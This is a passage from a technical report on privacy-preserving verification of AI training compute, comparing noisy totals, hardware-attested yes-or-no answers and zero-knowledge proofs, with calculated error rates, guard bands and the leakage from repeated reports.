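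The auditor then picks training steps at random. The developer repeats the calculation for each one and proves that it matches the hashes. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of the numbers in a result, an auditor who checked 4,605 of them at random would miss the tampering about once in 10^20 attempts. Each proof also adds the step's operations to a running count and confirms that the count is still within the limit.

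Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to do their arithmetic in the same order each time. Baker and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The new design avoids most of that increase by checking samples instead of repeating the whole calculation inside the proof.

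This version keeps the architecture secret but makes the running count public. A verifier could calculate the cluster's speed from how fast the count rises, which is far more than a yes-or-no answer would reveal. A proof could in principle also hide the count and show only that it is below the limit.

| | Total with noise | Yes or no from protected hardware | Yes or no from a zero-knowledge proof |
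|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | An approximate total | Which side of the threshold the run is on | The same, plus a running count in the current design |
| What the two sides must trust | The readings, and either a proof of the noise or protected hardware | The readings, the hardware, its maker and the program | The network devices, the cryptography and a public checking program |
| How ready it is | Noise software is in use, but trustworthy readings are missing | Companies use enclaves for private AI services, but not to meter training | A design, with a working version estimated for about 2029 |

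In April 2026, Ansari judged that on-chip metering, cryptographic proofs of training, and enclaves secure enough for treaties all still needed research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

Enclaves can now cover several GPUs at once, which removes one of Ansari's reasons for doubting them. NVIDIA supports protected virtual machines that include eight Hopper GPUs, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack of Vera Rubin chips. At 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 racks to attest to their work and combine their totals.

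Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems with the zero-knowledge design and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They think the riskiest step is proving the backward pass for a model of meaningful size. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3.

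The operator needs a trustworthy total before it can add noise, so adding noise still depends on trustworthy readings, which are in short supply. If the only question is whether a run passed a fixed threshold, and protected hardware can already calculate the total, a yes-or-no answer is more accurate and harder to manipulate than a noisy total. Noise is more useful when the verifier needs to know the run's approximate size, or when the operator can't accept an exact answer near the threshold.

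### Asking more than once

Yes-or-no answers reveal little only if the verifier can't keep choosing new thresholds. Suppose the verifier knows that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used between 10^23 and 10^27 operations. It first asks whether the total was above 10^25, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and the answer is no. It then asks whether the total was above 10^24, and the answer is yes. It asks the same about 3.2 × 10^24 and gets another yes, so it now knows that the total was between 3.2 × 10^24 and 10^25.

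Each answer halves the remaining range. Ten answers divide it by 1,024 (2^10), which would locate any total in this range to within about 0.9 per cent. A competitor who also knew DeepSeek's chip-hours could then place its 16-bit utilisation in a window about 0.3 percentage points wide. Ten regulators with one threshold each could learn as much if they chose their thresholds in this way and shared the answers.

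The two sides should therefore fix the thresholds in advance. The European and American thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 divide all runs into only three groups, however often the verifier asks about them. If the thresholds are part of the program that the hardware attests to, a new threshold changes the program's hash, and the operator can refuse to run the changed program.

If the verifier needs to choose thresholds freely, the operator can draw noise once, add it to the total, and answer every question by comparing the noisy total with the threshold. The verifier could then learn only the noisy total, however many questions it asked, so ε would stay the same. However, answers about thresholds near the true total would often be wrong.

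The sparse vector technique can be used to compare many different totals with a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold as well as to each comparison, and uses up little of the privacy guarantee as long as nearly all the answers are "below". Sun and He leave a verifiable version to future work.

### Cankaya's objection to totals

Even a perfectly accurate and private total may be of little use. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that totals alone would not be enough to catch covert AI development or use. A treaty might require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, deploy only approved models, or block certain uses such as fraud, and two companies with the same total could differ on all of these points.

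Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of AI work. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic, and the verifier would receive only hashes of it. The verifier could later pick random samples, which would be checked in a sealed environment on site that releases an answer in an agreed format. The design does not rely on commercial enclaves alone, because rival states are unlikely to trust a foreign manufacturer to resist its own government.

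The objection is strong for a treaty about how countries use AI, but weaker for the state laws and the EU's AI Act, which use the total to decide which developers have extra duties. Regulators then check compliance with those duties in other ways, such as audits and incident reports.

A total can also be a first signal in a system with several layers. A verifier could compare a site's declared total with its electricity use, and inspect more closely only the sites where the two disagree. Classifiers that identify training workloads could add a further check, and an operator who wanted to cheat would have to make its false account consistent with every layer. Cankaya also favours several layers of detection, arguing that a state that wants to cheat secretly must never be caught.

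The first signal has to be hard to explain away, though. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can plausibly blame a mismatch on a malfunction. If the operator drew the noise alone, the cheater could also blame the noise. With jointly drawn noise, the verifier could rule out a dishonest draw and calculate how often honestly drawn noise would produce a mismatch as large as the one observed.

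## How much noise still lets a verifier confirm training scale

Noise protects an operator only if it is large enough to hide something, but larger noise makes the verifier more likely to misjudge whether a run exceeds a threshold. The error rate is simple to calculate, but there is less evidence from real hardware. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary processors, where Intel has altered energy readings for security since 2020.

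### Noise in processor energy readings

Intel's processors keep a running total of the energy they use and update it about once a millisecond. Switching a transistor takes energy, so the total depends slightly on the data a program is processing. An attack called PLATYPUS used these readings to infer secrets such as cryptographic keys.

Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes two fixes. A Linux update stopped ordinary programs from reading the energy total. That doesn't stop an attacker who administers the machine and wants to spy on a secure enclave inside it, so Intel also altered the readings. In 2020 it replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the processor's activity, and one-second readings could be wrong by up to 50 per cent. In 2021 Intel instead added random noise and changed how often the reported energy updates. Since 2024 the noise on server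 processors has grown with the power they draw, which makes it similar to multiplicative noise.

The 2021 version typically changes a reading by 5 to 15 per cent over a tenth of a second, but by less than 2 per cent over a full second. Independent errors would cancel at roughly this rate. If the errors kept cancelling this way for a day, the day's energy total would be wrong by less than 0.01 per cent. The noise therefore hides brief changes but leaves total energy and average power almost exact.

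Intel gives the example of a program that uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another. With the filter on, either set might produce a reading anywhere from 165 to 185 joules, so a single reading is nearly useless to an attacker. But if the processor adds fresh noise with that spread to the true value each time, an attacker could average about 90 readings and identify the right data 95 per cent of the time.

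Intel doesn't publish attack success rates with and without the filter. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of energy-based attacks, concludes that the noise stops working once an attacker has collected enough readings. It also describes attackers who got around the filter by combining energy readings with another kind of processor attack.

### Noise in performance counters

Researchers have measured attacks on confidential virtual machines before and after adding noise. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a cloud company rents to a customer. A confidential one encrypts its memory so the company can't read it, but on AMD's processors the company can still read performance counters, such as the number of instructions completed.

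In *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels* (2024), Lou, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to infer a customer's activity from four hardware performance counters. The networks had to identify which of 45 websites the customer was visiting, count keystrokes, and list the layers of a neural network the customer was running.

The Aegis defence runs inside the virtual machine. It can't directly change the counter values the cloud company reads, so it raises them by running extra instructions, with the number set by Laplace noise. A second version links each random number to earlier readings, which gave better protection at the same ε.

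In *TEEcorrelate*, Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues propose that future processors update the visible counters only after about a million instructions, and then shift each value by a random amount of at most 1,024. The processor always calculates the shift from the true count, so errors don't build up. The attacks they studied were on cryptographic software and one-time passwords.

| Defence | Attack without noise | Attack with noise | Cost |
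|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 98.6% of websites, 95.5% of keystroke counts and 90.5% of network layers correct | About 2% correct | Programs 3 to 4% slower and 7 to 8% more processor use, at ε = 1 |
| TEEcorrelate | 0.58 to 429 seconds to succeed | 1 to 776 days to succeed (calculated) | Under 0.09% (estimated) |

The Aegis result is less reassuring for an AI developer than it looks, because the attacker had trained on recordings without noise. When Lou and colleagues let the attacker train on noisy recordings, the Laplace version needed a smaller ε, and therefore more noise, to keep the attacker's accuracy low. They left this case out of their overhead figures because they thought such an attacker was unrealistic. But a verifier would know the noise settings because it had agreed to them, so it could train on noisy data from the start.

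The guarantee is also weaker than ε = 1 suggests, because it covers only a single reading. Each website recording contained 3,000 readings of each counter, so the combined guarantee for the Laplace version could be as weak as ε = 3,000 per counter. The evidence that Aegis works is the fall in the attack's accuracy, which a better attack might partly reverse.

Lou and colleagues accept that an attacker could average away the noise by recording the same secret many times. They argue that a cloud company can't force a customer to repeat an activity. For cases where it can, they suggest attaching a fixed amount of noise to each secret. But a training run repeats nearly the same calculation at every step, so a verifier would get thousands of recordings of the same secret without having to force any repetition.

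Weissteiner and colleagues object that Aegis can only push counts upward, which makes them less useful to the cloud company. Their own design avoids this, and its average error was close to zero in a test on a real series of counts. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise's width, so doubling the width makes an attack take four times as long.

An error of 1,024 is tiny compared with the number of operations in a training run. TEEcorrelate can hide whether one particular event happened, such as a step that depends on a single bit of a key, while leaving the total accurate enough for billing. A verifier could use that total to confirm the scale of training, but a competitor could also use it to calculate utilisation almost exactly.

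### Tests on AI accelerators

Nobody appears to have published a similar test that adds noise to an AI accelerator's reported counters and measures how well an attack works before and after. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested rounding and less frequent readings on graphics chips, but not noise. Rahman and Tajdari used unaltered counters to detect training.

The closest evidence concerns accidental interference. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues read a GPU's power and temperature seven times a second while it ran small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. From two-minute recordings, their classifier identified a model's family about nine times in ten and its numbers of layers and attention heads every time. It remained over 89 per cent accurate when other programs were running on the same chip. They had trained it on other recordings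 of the same models, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar one. When they reported that telemetry leaked these details, NVIDIA advised disabling it for sensitive uses, which would also deprive a verifier of the data.

Some researchers add noise to the physical signal rather than to the report. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes a chip with an extra circuit that draws varying amounts of power to disguise the model's calculations. This would also affect an outside power meter's readings, but the circuit uses more energy.

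An operator could also make the training work itself irregular. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, random pauses between steps hid training in at most 24 per cent of five-minute windows, at a setting that increased the time per token by 159 per cent. Varying the amount of work per step hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows without slowing the chips. But a small language model trained this way needed 93 per cent more computation to learn as much, and a day of readings was still enough to detect 87 per cent of the simulated runs. Adding noise to a reported total doesn't slow training, but it also doesn't affect other sources of information, such as a meter on the power supply.

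### Error rates at a threshold

No test on accelerators is available, so the effect of noise on a reported total has to be calculated. With multiplicative noise, the operator multiplies its total by e^*Y*, where *Y* is Laplace noise with scale *b* = ln(*k*)/ε.

If a run's true total is *m* times the threshold, the reported total falls below the threshold when *Y* is less than −ln(*m*). The noise is negative half the time, and its size exceeds ln(*m*) with probability e^(−ln(*m*)/*b*). The chance of a wrong answer is therefore:

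error rate = ½ × *m*^(−ε / ln *k*)

For *k* = 1.5 and ε = 1, the exponent is about −2.47. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is five times a threshold of 10^26, so *m* is 5 and the error rate is half of 0.019, or about 0.9 per cent.

| True total compared with the threshold | Reported below it, *k* = 1.5 | Reported below it, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times over | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5 times over | 0.9% | 5% |
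| 2 times over | 9% | 18% |
| 1.3 times over | 26% | 34% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |

The noise is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the same figures apply to false alarms. At *k* = 1.5, a run at half the threshold has a 9 per cent chance of appearing above it, and a run at a fifth of the threshold has a 0.9 per cent chance. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, so it would cause a false alarm about once in 9,000 reports at *k* = 1.5 and once in 280 at *k* = 2. The European threshold of 10^25 is only three times DeepSeek-V3's total, so the chances rise to 3 per cent at *k* = 1.5 and 10 per cent at *k* = 2.

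Those percentages matter more if most runs are well below the threshold. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports at *k* = 2, of which five come from runs at twice the threshold and 95 from runs at a fifth of it. On average, it would correctly flag about four runs and wrongly flag nearly five, so more than half of the flagged runs would be below the threshold. At *k* = 1.5, it would correctly flag between four and five runs and wrongly flag about one.

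Inverting the formula shows how much noise the verifier can accept. The next table gives the largest factor *k* that the operator can hide at ε = 1 while keeping the verifier's error rate within a chosen limit.

| Run the verifier wants to recognise | Largest *k* for 5% errors | Largest *k* for 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times over the threshold | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 times over | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 5 times over | 2.0 | 1.5 |
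| 10 times over | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Only the noise scale *b* affects the errors, so *k* = 1.5 at ε = 1 gives the same results as *k* = 2 at ε = 1.7. A larger *k* would therefore be no concession to the operator if the verifier raised ε to match.

Replacing Laplace noise with a better-designed kind would not help much near the threshold. Suppose one run is just above the threshold, another is just below it, and their totals differ by a factor of *k*. With any method that satisfies differential privacy for this pair at ε = 1, a verifier will misjudge at least one of them at least 27 per cent of the time. With Laplace noise, the verifier will misjudge each of them 30 per cent of the time if the threshold lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

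These error rates assume that the total was correct before the operator added noise. The European Commission's margin allows the operator's estimate to be 30 per cent too low. For a run at twice the threshold, an error of that size would make the starting figure 1.4 times the threshold. At *k* = 1.5, the chance of missing the run would then rise from 9 to 22 per cent.

### Guard bands

A verifier can choose which error it would rather make by setting a separate action level above or below the legal threshold. The gap between the two is a *guard band*. The table shows how often the verifier would flag a run at three action levels, with *k* = 1.5 and ε = 1.

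| True total | Flagged if the action level is 5 × 10^25 | Flagged if it is 10^26 | Flagged if it is 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10^26 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

A regulator looking for developers who owe safety reports might choose the lower level, since a false alarm leads only to some correspondence. In the example of 100 reports, it would catch nearly all five runs above the threshold, but false alarms would rise from about one to five. A state that might accuse a treaty partner of cheating would have reason to choose the higher level. It would wrongly flag a run at half the threshold only 2 per cent of the time, but would miss half of the runs at twice the threshold.

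To miss no more than 5 per cent of runs exactly at the threshold, the verifier would have to act on reports above 3.9 × 10^25 at *k* = 1.5, or above 2 × 10^25 at *k* = 2. Changing the action level doesn't weaken the operator's protection, because the verifier only reinterprets a number it already has.

The verifier could also set two action levels and ask for a closer check of any reading between them. At *k* = 1.5, levels of 3.9 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 would keep both kinds of error at or below 5 per cent. A run at the threshold would land between them 90 per cent of the time. If the closer check revealed the exact total, the noise would protect only runs with readings outside the two levels. It would be better for protected hardware to report only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

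At *k* = 2, the upper level would be 24 times the lower one. Much of the frontier could fall between them, and the verifier would need the closer check so often that it might as well start with that check.

Noise with a fixed limit would make the guard band exact. If the random factor were always between a half and two, for example, a verifier that acted on any report above 5 × 10^25 operations would never miss a run above 10^26. But fixed limits break differential privacy's guarantee, because some reports then rule out some totals. A report of 3 × 10^26 would prove that the run used at least 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Weissteiner and colleagues therefore use a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so that their random shifts almost never reach the limit.

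### A recipient who knows the chip-hours

If a competitor knows a run's chip-hours, its estimate of the run's utilisation will be wrong by the same factor as the noisy total. In 95 per cent of reports, Laplace noise changes the total by a factor of less than 20^*b*. With ε = 1, this limit is 3.4 at *k* = 1.5 and 8 at *k* = 2.

Suppose the competitor calculates a utilisation of 35 per cent from a report with *k* = 1.5. With a 3.4-fold error either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 118 per cent, and the competitor already knows it can't exceed 100. Without any report, an outsider would probably have assumed roughly 30 to 50 per cent, which is a far narrower range than the report alone provides.

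The noise keeps the competitor from measuring utilisation, but the report can still help it choose between values within the narrower range. Suppose the competitor thinks utilisation is equally likely to be 30 or 50 per cent. One report at *k* = 1.5 can multiply the odds between them by at most 3.5, and a competitor who always picks the likelier value would be right 73 per cent of the time instead of half the time. At *k* = 2, it would be right 65 per cent of the time.

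More noise would hide utilisation better, but the verifier can tolerate little more, because at *k* = 2 it already misses 18 per cent of runs at twice the threshold. The verifier and the operator would find it easier to agree if the rule covered only runs at five or ten times the threshold. The verifier could then tolerate more noise than the operator needs to hide utilisation within the usual range of guesses.

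### Repeated reports

All of this assumes one report. If the operator draws new noise for each report, the competitor can average the logarithms of the reports to reduce the error. The table shows the 95 per cent confidence range for utilisation if the reports happen to average to the true value of 35 per cent.

| Independent reports | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100% | 4 to 100% |
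| 4 | 20 to 62% | 13 to 94% |
| 10 | 24 to 50% | 19 to 65% |
| 30 | 28 to 43% | 25 to 50% |
| 100 | 31 to 39% | 29 to 42% |

With about 20 reports at *k* = 1.5, or 57 at *k* = 2, the competitor could get a range as narrow as the 30 to 50 per cent an outsider might have assumed. The competitor would learn something new from every report after that. With many reports, taking the median would give a somewhat narrower range than taking the average.

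Noise with a fixed limit would lose its effect faster as reports accumulate. If each report were the true total multiplied by a random factor between a half and two, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the highest and lowest of 30 reports would typically confine the true total to a window about 9 per cent wide, because any total outside it would require a factor beyond the limit.

Averaging more reports makes the verifier more certain of the total, but it always helps the competitor estimate the utilisation just as much. Averaging ten reports at *k* = 1.5 would cut the verifier's chance of missing a run at twice the threshold from 9 per cent to well under 0.1 per cent.

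Reusing one draw of noise prevents this for a single run, but a developer trains many models, often with the same software and similar utilisation. If it reported four such runs with separate noise, a competitor who knew the chip-hours of each run could combine the reports and estimate the developer's typical utilisation as between about 20 and 62 per cent at *k* = 1.5.

The developer could instead apply the same secret factor to all its runs. A competitor would then learn exactly how utilisation changed from one run to the next, but would learn its level only if the true total of one run became public. The verifier would face more risk, because if the factor happened to be one-fifth, every run between one and five times the threshold would appear to fall below it.

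### Five possible releases

An operator could release much more or much less information than a noisy total. The table below compares five options, from raw counters to a yes-or-no answer.

Energy readings are weaker evidence of scale than operation counts. In tests on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found a way to schedule undeclared work so that the total energy still matched the declared work. The undeclared work came to at least 41 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format.

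The evidence on architecture comes from more frequent readings than those in the table. Chaudhuri and colleagues read their counters seven times a second, and Tang and colleagues' recordings from a university cluster had about nine readings a second. One reading a second would probably reveal less.

In the table, "measured" entries come from experiments on real chips, "simulated" ones from a computer model, and "derived" ones from calculation or reasoning. The binned total uses bins that span a factor of two, with one edge on the threshold. The noisy total uses *k* = 1.5 and ε = 1. The last three rows assume the total is correct before the operator releases anything, and their efficiency entries assume the recipient knows the chip-hours.

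| Release | Confirms scale | Shows that the work was training | Exposes architecture | Exposes efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counters, once a second | Weakly from energy (measured); well from tensor activity and clock speed, if the readings are honest (derived) | Yes, with 98.2% accuracy, but 43 to 87% for the hardest disguised work (measured) | Probably (measured only at 7 to 9 readings a second) | Yes, if tensor activity is included (derived) |
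| Hourly averages of the same counters | As well as raw counters, if the operator converts to operations before averaging (derived) | Probably not: one-second averaging already cut detection from site power to 32% (simulated) | Slightly, through memory use (derived) | As much as raw counters (derived) |
| One binned total | Yes, except when measurement error moves a run across the threshold (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | To within a factor of 2 (derived) |
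| One noisy total | Usually: wrong 0.9% of the time at five times the threshold and 9% at twice (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | To within a factor of 3.4 either way, 95% of the time (derived) |
| Yes or no | Yes (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | Only an upper or lower limit (derived) |
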